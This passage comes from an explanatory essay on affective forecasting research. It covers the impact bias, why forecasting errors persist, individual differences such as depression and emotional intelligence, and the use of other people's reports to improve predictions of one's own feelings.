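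People could tell in advance which days would be better or worse than usual, but they exaggerated the differences. When someone forecast a day 10 points more positive than their own average, it was on average only 2.6 points more positive, and the figure for negative feelings was 2.5. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because people can't foresee everything that will happen in a day and ratings are never perfectly reliable. But if someone cancels plans because tomorrow looks 10 points worse than usual, most of that difference probably won't appear.

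A second study followed 69 students and alumni, most of them women, for two weeks. Each morning they named the event they were least looking forward to that day, and in the evening they rated how it had made them feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, their predictions were 0.16 points too high for negative feelings and 0.15 points too low for positive feelings. They overestimated boredom and anxiety by about twice as much as negative feelings overall, but were accurate about sadness and disgust.

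These errors are small partly because the events were mild. The average rating of negative feelings was 1.71, only 0.71 above the bottom of the scale, so an error of 0.16 is more than a fifth of the average reaction. In about a quarter of the evening surveys, people said the event had not gone at all as they expected, so some of the error may come from mistakes about what would happen rather than how it would feel.

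Other studies of everyday forecasts disagree about the direction of the error. Moeck and colleagues cite two in which people overestimated both their positive and their negative feelings for the coming week, and one in which people underestimated both over two weeks. People may misjudge how much emotion of any kind they will feel over a whole period, but they seem to expect a particular unpleasant event to be more purely unpleasant than it is.

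### Which findings other researchers have repeated

Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that researchers have repeatedly found the impact bias in many groups and settings. Later studies using the usual procedure support this. Students overestimated how an exam grade would affect their general happiness in both 2012 and 2019, and voters made the same error about the elections of 2008 and 2016. Results for specific questions are less consistent. Students accurately predicted the strength of their feelings in the first exam study but overestimated it in the second.

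Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) re-examined forecasts about starting and ending romantic relationships in three studies, one of which followed people over time. They again found that people were generally inaccurate, and Levine and colleagues used their results to calculate errors of 0.85, 1.67 and 1.43 standard deviations. The same calculation gives −0.10 for the original 1998 relationship study, even though people in it who had not been through a break-up predicted much more unhappiness than recently separated people reported. This figure is hard to reconcile with the published averages, and it shows how much a single entry in a meta-analysis can depend on coding.

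Some replications tested only part of the original claim. The second newspaper study confirmed that people expected to feel worse than they did after a short interruption. It did not test the original study's main point, that readers recover more easily when they have someone to blame. The second space study confirmed that a diary makes forecasts less extreme, but it could not show that the diary makes them more accurate, because the accident was imaginary.

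None of these studies repeated the comparison of professors granted or denied tenure, which still depends on seven recent denials. For lasting changes, the best comparison is Odermatt and Stutzer's research on home buyers. Their survey asked people how satisfied they expected to be with their lives in five years, without asking them to imagine buying a home, so the buyers' overestimates are less likely to come from misreading the question.

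## Why the errors persist and whether they serve a purpose

A football fan may see his team lose six times in a season and recover within days each time, yet still expect to be miserable after the next defeat. To learn from this, he has to compare what he predicted with how he then felt and adjust his next prediction, but he can misremember both the prediction and the feeling. Some researchers also suspect that exaggerated forecasts persist because they are useful, since someone who expects success to feel wonderful may work harder for it.

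### Misremembered forecasts

Earlier studies had found that people misremember their feelings. For example, supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore overestimated how much the 2000 election would affect their happiness, and later remembered feeling the way they had predicted. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, tested whether people misremember their forecasts too. The table shows three of their results. The last row is about how much one jellybean would affect students' enjoyment of the next.

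| Group and scale | Forecast | Experience | Remembered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 fans of the losing Super Bowl team, general happiness (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 |
| 73 McCain supporters, happiness about Obama's victory (1 to 9) | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| 30 students, effect of the previous jellybean (points) | 29.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 |

In each case, people remembered a forecast closer to what they had experienced. Some of the McCain supporters recalled their forecast before rating their current happiness, and they made the same error, so people were not just trying to be consistent with an answer they had already given. (These supporters overestimated their unhappiness about the election result itself, unlike McCain's supporters in the study by Levine and colleagues.)

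Present mood seems to influence these memories. In June 2008, 52 students listened to cheerful Mozart or sombre Mahler and recalled how happy they had expected to be if Obama won the Democratic nomination. The Mozart group remembered expecting 6.75 out of 9 and the Mahler group 5.54 (p = .050). But nobody had asked these students for a forecast earlier in the year, so the music may have influenced a guess rather than a memory.

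Meyvis and colleagues argue that misremembering prevents learning because people and animals learn when an experience violates their expectations. A simple version of this idea is

new forecast = f + k(e − m)

where f is the original forecast, e is the experience, m is the remembered forecast and k is the speed of learning. Suppose a woman forecasts 80, experiences 50 and has a k of 0.5. If she remembers her forecast correctly, her next one is 80 + 0.5 × (50 − 80) = 65. If she remembers forecasting 55, it is 80 + 0.5 × (50 − 55) = 77.5.

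She doesn't simply predict 55 next time. Meyvis and colleagues argue that the next event is usually similar but not identical, so people make a new forecast from the same mistaken beliefs. The researchers accept that misremembering might improve forecasts when exactly the same experience recurs.

They tested the effect on learning in two ways. In one study, 40 students named an important purchase they were considering and predicted that they would be much happier at the end of the semester if they made it. Two months later, the 11 who had made the purchase were no happier than the 29 who had not. Students whose memories of their forecasts were more accurate then lowered their rating of how much purchases affect happiness by 0.71 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.27 for the rest. The link between memory errors and learning was only marginally significant (p = .055).

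In the other test, students predicted how differently a jellybean flavour they found middling would taste after their favourite flavour and after their least favourite. They expected an average difference of 34.5 points, but when they ate the jellybeans a month later, it was only 8.9. All the students then made the same kind of forecast for ice cream, 22 of them after seeing their original jellybean forecasts. The reminded students predicted an effect 31.8 points smaller than they had for jellybeans, while the others predicted one only 11.9 points smaller (p = .024).

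This comparison probably overstates the reminder's effect. The published averages imply that the reminded students started with more extreme forecasts, at about 41 points against 30. For ice cream, the two groups predicted about 9 and 18 points, so their new forecasts differed by 9 points, not 20. People who start with an unusually extreme forecast also tend to make a milder one next time, even without a reminder. Since nobody ate the ice cream, we don't know whose forecasts were more accurate. The experiment gives some evidence that reminders help, but it did not test the impact bias.

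A better forecast does not always show that someone has learned. Meyvis and colleagues describe a study in which people who got bad results on a personality test were less upset than they had predicted, and then expected similar tests to upset them less. They may have learned how well they cope, or just decided that such tests are worthless.

### Remembering the extreme case

People can also mispredict because they remember a real but unusual experience. Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005), in *The least likely of times*, asked some participants to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only those who were free to recall any instance made extreme forecasts. The others knew their example was unusual and seem to have allowed for it.

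This could explain why long experience does not help. Suppose a man has been to the dentist ten times, and his pain was 20 out of 100 on nine visits and 90 on the other. His average is 27, but if he remembers the worst visit and takes it as typical, he expects 90. More visits give him more evidence about the average, but also more chances to have a very bad one that he remembers. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that the researchers suggest prompting people to recall an extreme case so that they notice how unrepresentative it is.

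### Whether exaggeration makes people try harder

Memory errors explain how exaggerated forecasts could persist even if they did nothing but harm. The argument that they persist because they help has four premises:

1. People expect outcomes to affect their feelings more than they will.
2. Expecting a stronger feeling makes people work harder for an outcome.
3. Working harder makes success more likely.
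4. The exaggeration persists because of this benefit.

People exaggerate how they will feel about many events but not all, as Buechel, Morewedge and Zhang argue in *Impact bias or underestimation?* (2016). Anyone who claims that exaggeration exists to motivate people needs to explain why people sometimes underestimate how much they will enjoy things within their reach, such as a conversation with a stranger.

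The main evidence for the second premise comes from *Motivated underpinnings of the impact bias in affective forecasts*, in which Morewedge and Buechel (2013) propose that people exaggerate strategically, to motivate themselves to bring an event about. In their experiments, the impact bias was greater among people who had already chosen which of two events to attempt. This makes sense if the bias serves a purpose, because people need an accurate comparison while they are choosing and a reason to keep going afterward. They also examined whether more extreme forecasts change how much effort people make, and they describe their four experiments as the first support for the idea.

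Other attempts to find such an effect have had less success. In five experiments on performance tasks, people who valued success more and thought it more likely did not overestimate their feelings more. But these differences in motivation did not affect performance either, so the experiments may never have made anyone try harder. In two of the experiments, when performance itself served as the measure of motivation, more motivated people showed some sign of overestimating more.

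Effort and extreme forecasts could also be linked because effort changes the forecast. In support of this, *Work More, Then Feel More*, a set of experiments from 2014, reports that people who had put more effort into a task expected to be happier if they succeeded. The researchers did not measure how happy people later were, and success may really feel better after more effort, so these higher forecasts may have been correct.

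People also forecast how the work itself will feel. *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?* (2020) gives the example of an employee writing a report, whose motivation may depend on both the praise she hopes for and how unpleasant she expects the writing to be. If she exaggerates both, she may work no harder than she would with accurate forecasts.

### When trying harder does not pay

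The third premise is plausible for an exam and plainly false for an election result, on which one voter has almost no influence. Even where effort works, it has a cost. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples is preparing for her job interview. Getting the job will really make her 4 units happier, and preparing well enough to have a probability p of getting it costs her 5p² units. Her average gain is

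4p − 5p²

which is highest at p = 0.4, where it is 0.8. If she instead expects the job to make her 6 units happier, she maximises 6p − 5p² and prepares until p = 0.6. Her real average gain is then (4 × 0.6) − (5 × 0.36) = 0.6. The exaggeration has made her more likely to get the job but, on average, less happy.

The exaggeration could still benefit her if she would otherwise put off preparing, or if she wants the job for reasons other than her own happiness. But a higher success rate alone does not show that it is good for her.

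Exaggeration can also stop people from trying at all. Suppose a woman is considering an application that has an even chance of success. Success would actually add 3 units of happiness and failure would take away 2, so applying would gain her an average of (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 2) = 0.5. If she expects success to add 4 and failure to take away 5, she predicts an average loss of 0.5 and doesn't apply. Had she already been committed to applying, the same forecasts would have made her prepare harder, because the gap between success and failure would have seemed to be 9 units instead of 5. Whether exaggerated dread motivates or deters people therefore depends partly on whether they can avoid the attempt.

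People can often avoid a loss, for example by refusing a favourable bet, as most people did before the coin-toss study. Kermer and colleagues point out that avoiding losses this way can leave people no richer and no happier.

### Evolutionary models

Some economists have proposed that feelings evolved as an incentive, which would explain why satisfaction fades. In Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, a person such as a hunter-gatherer chooses how to look for fruit and feels happy or unhappy with the result. Happiness has an upper and a lower limit, and people cannot tell apart two options that promise almost the same amount of it. Natural selection would then favour feelings that respond strongly to differences near the result the person can currently achieve, much as a pupil adjusts to the available light. In the simplest version, happiness V depends on whether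 the harvest y reaches a reference point ŷ:

V = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and V = 0 if y < ŷ

The reference point moves with the person's own past results and with other people's. In one of Rayo and Becker's examples it is

ŷ = own last harvest + (others' average now − others' last average)

Suppose a woman gathered 10 fruits last time and gathers 12 this time, while her neighbours' average rises from 8 to 11. Her reference point is 10 + (11 − 8) = 13, so she is disappointed with 12. If she and her neighbours gather these same amounts again next time, her reference point falls to 12 and she is content.

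This model explains why people adapt, but it doesn't require them to mispredict their adaptation. Rayo and Becker suggest, as one possible interpretation, that people are unaware of it. If a poor harvest today lowers the standard for tomorrow, someone who knows this might gather less on purpose. But if the standard depends on what she could have gathered with full effort, gathering less gains her nothing, and she can foresee her adaptation without losing the incentive to work.

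Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* that misprediction does have a function. They start from the California study and imagine a person who makes two choices in a row. After the first, her feelings adjust to her new situation so that they can guide the second. If she foresaw this, she would expect to feel much the same later even after a bad first choice, so she would have less reason to choose well.

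One of their examples shows the cost. A woman makes an investment x between 0 and 1, which reduces her fitness (her reproductive success) by x² at first. If that loss carries over in full to the next period, and the investment then pays 2x, her total fitness is

2x − 2x²

This is highest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. A woman who does not foresee her adjustment chooses 0.5. A woman who foresees it ignores the early loss because she knows her later feelings will adjust to it, so she invests the full 1 and ends up with a fitness of 0. Correct foresight makes her too patient here, not lazy. In another of their examples, the first choice brings an early gain and a later loss, and foresight makes her give up the gain entirely.

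These models show that selection could favour such feelings under certain assumptions, but they are not evidence that it did. They also fit Morewedge and Buechel's result poorly, because a general failure to foresee adaptation would affect people both before and after they choose, so it would not explain why they exaggerate more afterwards.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith connects mistaken hopes with hard work. He describes a poor man's son who admires the rich and imagines how content he would be in a palace with servants and a carriage. The son works all his life to become rich. In the first month alone he suffers more fatigue and worry than he would have suffered in a lifetime without these things, and in old age he finds that wealth is no better than the peace he gave up. Yet Smith thinks it is good that nature deceives us like this, because the deception "keeps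 in continual motion the industry of mankind". He credits it with leading people to farm the land, found cities and develop the sciences.

The benefits Smith describes go mostly to other people. The son's ambition may feed his workers and improve his country while making him worse off, so Smith's story supports the claim that mistaken hopes are productive, but not that they are good for the people who have them. Smith attributes the mistake partly to misjudged comfort and partly to people's admiration for how ingeniously a palace or a watch serves its purpose, which they often value more than the purpose itself.

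### Motivation or plain inattention

Even if exaggeration raises effort and effort is beneficial, the fourth premise may be false. The sound of a heartbeat helps doctors, but hearts did not evolve to make a noise. Similarly, people may exaggerate because they cannot think about everything at once (focalism), and work harder as a side effect. Focalism also explains why fans and voters exaggerate their feelings about results they cannot influence.

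Inattention to other activities could still explain Morewedge and Buechel's finding about choice, because someone who has just chosen a goal probably thinks about it more. A better test would randomly assign whether people can influence an outcome and whether they first describe the other activities that will fill the following week. If inattention is the whole explanation, influence should make no difference once people think about the outcome equally often. If people exaggerate to motivate themselves, those with influence should still make higher forecasts, and these should fall once the work is finished, even before they know the result. To show that the forecasts affect effort, researchers would also need to raise or lower them without changing the reward and measure how hard people work.

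An evolutionary claim would also need evidence that the tendency to exaggerate future feelings is partly inherited, and that people who had it raised more surviving children in the conditions in which it evolved, even after counting the opportunities they avoided out of dread.

### What correcting forecasts might cost

If exaggerated forecasts do motivate people, correcting them could reduce effort. In the interview example, an accurate forecast makes the woman happier on average but lowers her chance of getting the job from 60 to 40 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the job matters apart from her feelings. In Robson and Samuelson's model, choosing by experienced utility can only reduce fitness. They see no moral reason to maximise fitness, but they also see little reason to treat experienced utility as the right measure of a good life.

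The timing of a correction may also matter. A woman deciding between two jobs needs to know how each will feel, and exaggerating those feelings can lead her to choose the wrong one or keep her from applying. Once she has chosen sensibly and only has to prepare for the interview, an inflated hope may do less harm and perhaps some good. Morewedge and Buechel's results suggest that people already exaggerate more at this later stage, so advice about how the job will feel is likely to be most useful before she commits.

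## Who forecasts well and who forecasts badly

Forecasting errors can vary widely between people, which an average doesn't show. Psychologists have looked for traits that distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. They often subtract each person's experience from their forecast and correlate the difference with the trait, but these correlations are easy to misread.

### What subtraction can hide

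In this invented example, four people predict how much they will enjoy a party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and rate it afterwards.

| Person | Forecast | Experience | Forecast minus experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed, A | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Depressed, B | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Not depressed, C | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Not depressed, D | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both pairs made the same forecasts, but the depressed people enjoyed the party less, which is why depression correlates perfectly with overestimation in the last column. A researcher might conclude from this correlation that depressed people picture parties too brightly, but depression did not change their forecasts. Their error is still real, and they might have avoided it by allowing for their depression.

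For any trait T, the correlation with the error is

r(T, f − e) = [r(T, f) × s_f − r(T, e) × s_e] / s_(f−e)

where each s is a standard deviation. If the trait is unrelated to forecasts but lowers experience, the result is positive. *Theory of Mind and Social Informant Discrepancy in Autism* makes the same point about differences between parents' and children's ratings: such a correlation depends entirely on the two original measures. The reverse can also happen. A trait that lowers forecasts and experiences equally leaves the difference unchanged, so a researcher who looks only at the difference will miss it.

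Researchers can avoid the trap by reporting how the trait relates to forecasts and to experiences separately. If they want to know whether errors predict something later, such as a relapse, they can enter both ratings in a regression:

relapse = b₀ + b₁f + b₂e

*Adolescent Loneliness and Social Skills* explains that using the difference instead forces b₁ and b₂ to be equal in size and opposite in sign. If unhappy experiences alone predict relapse, b₁ will be near zero, and misprediction has nothing to do with relapse. In *Enhanced versus simply positive*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues developed a stricter test for research on people who see themselves too favourably. Under this test, the discrepancy can be credited with an effect only if the two coefficients have opposite signs.

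### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is skill at perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions. Dunn, Brackett and colleagues, in *On Emotionally Intelligent Time Travel* (2007), measured it using a 141-item test with scored answers. They asked 84 Yale students to predict their feelings after the 2004 presidential election and after getting a term paper back. Students with higher scores tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.22), and the section on managing emotions predicted accuracy best (r = −0.30). Among 38 Duke students who predicted their excitement after a basketball game, better scores on managing emotions also went with smaller errors (r = −0.59), but with so few students the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to −0.77.

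The third of students who were worst at managing emotions mispredicted their feelings about the election by 2.14 points on a 9-point scale, compared with 1.29 points for the best third. The errors were 2.71 versus 1.46 points for the paper and 3.08 versus 1.08 points for the game. Students' ratings of their own emotional intelligence did not predict accuracy, so asking people whether they understand their feelings is a poor way to find good forecasters. Women were more accurate than men at Yale but not at Duke.

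These errors ignore direction, so students could have seemed accurate just by giving moderate answers both times. Dunn and colleagues checked this and found no reliable link between emotional intelligence and how far students' ratings lay from the middle of the scale. They also considered whether students with high emotional intelligence were more determined to report feeling what they had predicted. If so, the link between emotional intelligence and accuracy should have been strongest among committed basketball fans, but it was no stronger among them. Later research with 511 people also found that those with higher emotional intelligence made more accurate forecasts, and that they improved more on a second forecasting task.

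Accuracy is only partly a stable skill. Yale students' errors about the election correlated with their errors about the paper at just 0.28, so one event tells us little about how good a forecaster someone is. If errors about any two events correlated at that level, the reliability of an average over k events would be

0.28k / [1 + 0.28(k − 1)]

For ten events this is about 0.80, so identifying a good forecaster would take many more events than most studies include.

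### Personality

Some traits affect people's experiences but hardly affect their forecasts. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010), in *Affective Forecasting and Individual Differences*, studied anxious attachment, a tendency to worry about whether a partner will accept and stay with you. The table shows results from their online survey of 1,010 people and from Hansenne (2019), who asked 105 Belgian students to predict how they would feel on the day of an exam result. Neuroticism is a tendency towards worry and low mood. The figures are correlations or standardised regression coefficients.

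| Trait and event | Link with forecast | Link with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious attachment, new relationship | −0.03 | −0.39 to −0.43 |
| Anxious attachment, break-up | 0.04 | −0.37 to −0.44 |
| Neuroticism, exam result | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Extraversion, exam result | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Anxiously attached people expected to be as happy in a new relationship as anyone else, but those in relationships were less happy. Errors about break-ups were largest among people with low attachment anxiety, who were much happier afterwards than forecasters expected. Anxiously attached people therefore seemed worse at forecasting new relationships and better at forecasting break-ups, although their forecasts of both hardly differed from other people's. The survey compared some people's forecasts with other people's happiness, but a study that followed students for ten weeks found a similar pattern among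 those who started a relationship.

"Personality neglect" is Quoidbach and Dunn's term for failing to consider one's own personality when predicting one's feelings. In *Personality Neglect* (2010), they found that students' general happiness affected how they felt two weeks after getting their grades but not how they had predicted they would feel. Neuroticism and optimism likewise affected people's feelings about Barack Obama's election but not their forecasts of those feelings. As a result, more neurotic people were more likely to overestimate how much pleasure the future would bring.

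The Belgian students' predictions reflected their personalities. From the published averages, correlations and standard deviations, we can estimate that a student one standard deviation above average in neuroticism predicted about 3.4 out of 7 and experienced 3.9. A student one standard deviation below average predicted 5.4 and experienced 5.0. The neurotic students were too gloomy, the opposite of what Quoidbach and Dunn found. But nobody told the students which grade to imagine, so the neurotic ones may have been too pessimistic about the exam rather than about their feelings. Hansenne also points out that these students rated their feelings eight hours after the result, not two weeks.

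Other evidence suggests that people partly allow for their dispositions. In the Australian study by Moeck and colleagues, people whose daily forecasts of positive feelings averaged 10 points higher than others' went on to feel about 8 points more positive. Hansenne describes research by Michael Hoerger and colleagues in which introverted and neurotic people correctly expected less pleasant reactions to events such as birthdays and Valentine's Day. People may know their usual mood but forget it when a striking event, such as an election, holds their attention.

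Introverts seem to make a different mistake. In *Personality and affective forecasting* (2013), a report of five studies, introverts expected acting extraverted to feel more unpleasant and embarrassing than extraverts did. When people actually behaved that way in the laboratory, they enjoyed it, and their experience was unrelated to how introverted they were. Introverts' forecasts were therefore too negative in this case, and those who stay home because of such forecasts won't find out that they were wrong.

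### Culture and age

In 2005, Lam and colleagues compared Canadians of European descent with East Asians and linked the differences in their forecasts to focalism. People who pay more attention to an event's surroundings should exaggerate its effect less. According to Dunn and colleagues, the evidence suggests that East Asians and older people may overestimate less, but their forecasts may still be inaccurate. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a group's average.

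Feng and Lu (2026), in *Divergent directions of bias*, found that the errors of two age groups cancel in this way. In China, 34 students and 34 people over 65 read descriptions of ten pictures and predicted how pleasant it would be to see them. A week later they saw the pictures. The students found the five pleasant pictures 1.27 points less pleasant than they had predicted, while the older people found them 1.06 points more pleasant. Each group's average error was about half the standard deviation of individual errors. Neither group made a reliable error about the unpleasant pictures.

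The age difference came mostly from how people felt when they saw the pictures. Age correlated at 0.35 with forecasts for the pleasant pictures and at 0.66 with experience, so the older people expected to enjoy the pictures somewhat more than the students did, and then enjoyed them much more. They may not have allowed for how strongly they now respond to pleasant things. But the older people came from the neighbourhood and the younger ones from a medical university, so the groups differed in more than age. A description of a picture also leaves out much of what makes it pleasant, and five pictures are too few to represent the pleasures of old age. In a study by Wootton and colleagues that Feng and Lu describe, both younger and older adults underestimated how positive they would feel during a short conversation.

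Feng and Lu also tested whether affective working memory, the ability to hold a feeling in mind, explains the age difference. Participants looked at one picture, held on to the feeling for three seconds, then judged whether a second picture affected them more or less strongly. Earlier studies by Frank and colleagues had linked this ability to more accurate forecasts, including forecasts of how people would feel about the 2020 presidential election. The older people did worse on the task, but their scores did not explain why their errors went in the opposite direction from younger people's. The study was too small to rule out a role for this ability. Within its margin of error, a difference of one standard deviation in task scores could shift the gap between forecast and experience by up to 0.6 points, about half of either group's error.

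### Depression

Depressed people expect less pleasure than others do, but their lower expectations may be accurate. In *Affective forecasting dynamics as an early intervention target in depression*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 38 students with many depressive symptoms and 53 with few. Three times a day for two weeks, the students named their next activity, predicted how pleasant it would feel and later rated how it had felt. The students with many symptoms gave forecasts that were 0.48 lower than the other students' and experience ratings that were 0.43 lower. On average, their forecasts were about as accurate as the other students' for the activities they went on to do.

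Depressed students were less accurate in the relative sense. After allowing for their other ratings, a pleasant forecast predicted a pleasant experience about half as strongly for them as for other students (0.09 against 0.16). Depressed students' forecasts also depended more on how they had felt during earlier activities. Yang and colleagues suggest that depressed people rely too much on bad experiences when they imagine the next activity, and too little on what will be different about it.

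Earlier experiments found that depressed people expect less pleasure and do not make the optimistic error that others make. Yang and colleagues say it is still disputed whether depressed people also expect too much distress, though some studies of forecasts for a whole week found that they overestimated their negative feelings more than others did.

Avoidance makes it hard to tell how accurately depressed people forecast. A depressed woman might expect to enjoy a dinner with friends at 2 out of 10 and an evening at home at 4. If she stays home and rates the evening a 4, the only forecast she tests is accurate, even if she would have rated the dinner a 6. Yang and colleagues excluded planned activities that the students did not carry out, and had no ratings for activities the students never planned. Depressed people could therefore look accurate in such a study even if mistaken forecasts kept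 them from things they would enjoy.

There is little direct evidence that these forecasts prolong depression. The students' average forecasts did not predict their symptoms after the two weeks once the researchers controlled for earlier symptoms. Some patterns in the forecasts did, such as how strongly one forecast carried over to the next. But the researchers used a stepwise procedure to select these patterns from several candidates in a small sample, so other studies need to replicate the result.

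### Anxiety and schizophrenia

People with anxiety typically err by expecting more fear than they end up feeling. Dunn and colleagues cite research by Cox and Swinson in which people with panic disorder and agoraphobia overpredicted their fear. They also cite work by Craske, Rapee and Barlow that connects the expectation of panic to what individual patients avoid. The error could plausibly maintain the disorder. A man who expects his fear on a bus to reach 90 out of 100 will walk instead, and won't learn that it would have reached only 50. But overprediction alone does not prove this, since he might avoid the bus even if he correctly expected a 50. Researchers would need to lower his forecast and see whether he then takes the bus.

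Researchers who study schizophrenia focus more on missing pleasure than on excessive fear. A common hypothesis is that patients can enjoy an activity while doing it but expect too little pleasure beforehand, and so rarely start. A patient who enjoys little and expects little would also rarely start, but her forecasts would be accurate. General questionnaires about how much people look forward to things cannot distinguish these two cases. They may also miss differences that appear in daily life. In the study by Yang and colleagues, depressed students did not differ significantly from others on such a questionnaire, although their daily forecasts were clearly lower.

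Treatment can appear to improve forecasting when it has only improved mood. If therapy raises a patient's enjoyment of parties from 50 to 65 while their forecast stays at 70, the error falls from 20 points to 5. A treatment study therefore needs to measure forecasts and experiences separately, before and after therapy. It should also record whether patients start doing things they used to avoid. Yang and colleagues propose mindfulness and training in flexible thinking to make depressed people's forecasts less rigid, but they did not test either.

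### Why one correction does not suit everyone

A correction that helps the average person can make other people's forecasts worse. If we subtracted the students' overestimate in the picture study, 1.27 points, from everyone's forecasts, the older people's underestimate would grow from 1.06 points to 2.33. A rule fitted to both groups would barely change any forecast, because the average error across all 68 people was only 0.11 points.

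Forecasts of overall life satisfaction raise the same problem. Hansenne cites a study by Bertoni and Corazzini in which 43 per cent of forecasts were too high, 31 per cent too low and 26 per cent accurate. Lowering every forecast would make more than half of them less accurate. Forecasts about everyday tasks may need little correction. In *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?*, 62 per cent of forecasts of positive feelings and 71 per cent of forecasts of negative feelings were within half a point of the experience.

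People with low emotional intelligence made larger forecasting errors, but they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate their feelings, so knowing that someone forecasts badly does not tell us which way to adjust the forecast. Even one person may need opposite corrections for different emotions. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, describe a study of people running a race who overestimated how nervous and frustrated they would feel but underestimated their confidence and pride. Advising them to expect weaker feelings in general would have improved the first two forecasts but worsened the other two.

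## What makes forecasts more accurate

A method that makes forecasts milder may not make them more accurate, and even a more accurate forecast may not improve the decision. Suppose a woman forecasts that her happiness in a new job will be 80 out of 100, but it would be 60, and she would be at 65 if she stayed in her current job. An exercise that moves her forecast a third of the way towards a neutral 50 lowers it to 70. This halves her error, but 70 is still above 65, so she takes the job and ends up less happy than if she had stayed. The same exercise can make forecasts less accurate when people expect too little, as they often do about talking to strangers.

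Any instruction that pulls forecasts towards neutral will seem to correct the error when researchers test it on events whose emotional impact people overestimate. To show that it improves accuracy, researchers have to compare the new forecasts with how people actually feel, preferably also for events whose impact people underestimate. To show that it improves decisions, they have to observe what people choose and how satisfied they are afterwards.

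### Asking someone who has had the experience

Surrogation means predicting one's own reaction from the reports of people who have already had the experience. Their reports reflect everything that affected them, including things a forecaster would not think of. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes an early experiment in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. Forecasters who knew what the prize was mispredicted how they would feel at the end, probably because they imagined the prize and neglected the task. Forecasters who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted accurately.

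The best-known test of whether another person's experience can improve a forecast is *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009). According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each had a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Some predicted how much they would enjoy the date from the man's photograph and profile. Others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. According to Time, the profile included details such as his height, home town and favourite film, and the other woman rated her enjoyment from 1 to 100. Predictions based on that rating missed the women's actual enjoyment by half as much, on average. Only 25 women made the predictions being compared, probably because the first woman to meet each man only supplied a rating.

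The women who used the profiles underestimated how much they would enjoy the date, so advice to expect less would have made their forecasts worse. But the ratings may be less useful than the experiment suggests. After making her forecast, each woman saw the information she had not yet received, so that everyone knew the same things before the date. The ratings may have been accurate partly because a high rating from another woman made the date more enjoyable, just as favourable reports made dull cartoons seem funnier.

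The second experiment tested predictions about a bad outcome. Eighty-eight students wrote a story, believing that someone would use it to assign them a positive, neutral or negative personality type. Half read descriptions of all three types before predicting how each result would make them feel. The others knew only how one earlier student had felt after getting the negative result. Everyone then got the negative result, and the prediction error was 63 per cent smaller among students who had relied on the earlier student's reaction. Since nobody got the positive result, the experiment can't show whether knowing another student's reaction would also improve predictions about a good outcome.

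### Why people don't use these reports fully

Most participants did not believe that another person's report was the better guide. Three quarters of the speed daters thought the profile would have been more helpful for predicting the date they had just had, and 84 per cent thought so for a future date. When the researchers explained the personality experiment to 63 other students, most also expected the descriptions to be more useful.

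Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, found that people rely too much on three beliefs that are only sometimes true: that a description is more useful than someone else's reaction, that a friend's reaction is more useful than a stranger's, and that a friend's advice is more useful than knowing how the friend felt. In a grant summary on Grantome, a research funding database, Gilbert and Wilson's team described research in which people expected friends' reports to be more useful than strangers', but the two were equally useful.

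Outside the laboratory, people usually have a description as well as a report, such as a hotel's photographs and its reviews. To test how people combine the two, Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine how happy they would be after a year with kidney disease, on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten patients had reported an average of 6.5. People who read only a description of the disease and its treatment predicted 3.83, while those who read only the patients' average predicted 5.69. Those who read both predicted 4.36, so adding the report closed only a fifth of the gap between the description-only prediction and the patients' average.

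The participants never had the disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to judge the accuracy of their forecasts by the patients' happiness. The researchers saw no reason to think that the participants would react differently from the patients. But the participants were 21 on average, and some may have had good reason to think that illness would affect them differently.

People may have discounted the report because they already had a frightening picture of kidney disease. To rule this out, Walsh and Ayton invented an illness called "piciloma" and varied how happy its patients supposedly said they were.

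| Reported happiness of patients | Prediction from report alone | Prediction from report and description |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.95 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 4.78 | 5.01 |
| 7 | 5.85 | 5.42 |

Each extra point in the report raised predictions by about 0.48 points when people had no other information, and by 0.21 points when they also had a description. Raising the number of patients from 10 to 1,000 made no reliable difference, so people were not just wary of a small sample.

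Reports can also mislead people. In another of Walsh and Ayton's studies, the doctor in the kidney disease scenario gave a false average of 2.5. People who read it predicted about 3.3 for themselves, further from what patients had actually reported than the 3.83 predicted by people who had no report.

Koreans and Americans seem to use other people's reports similarly. In *Just Because You Like It Doesn't Mean I Will Too*, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked both groups to predict how much they would like unusual food combinations. Both groups relied on another person's rating when they had no description of the food, but when they had a rating and a description, they relied more on the description.

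### When a report is more accurate than one's own forecast

Two kinds of error matter when choosing between a forecast and a report. One is bias, the average amount by which a method is too high or too low. The other is the scatter that remains around this average. They combine in the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the remaining error

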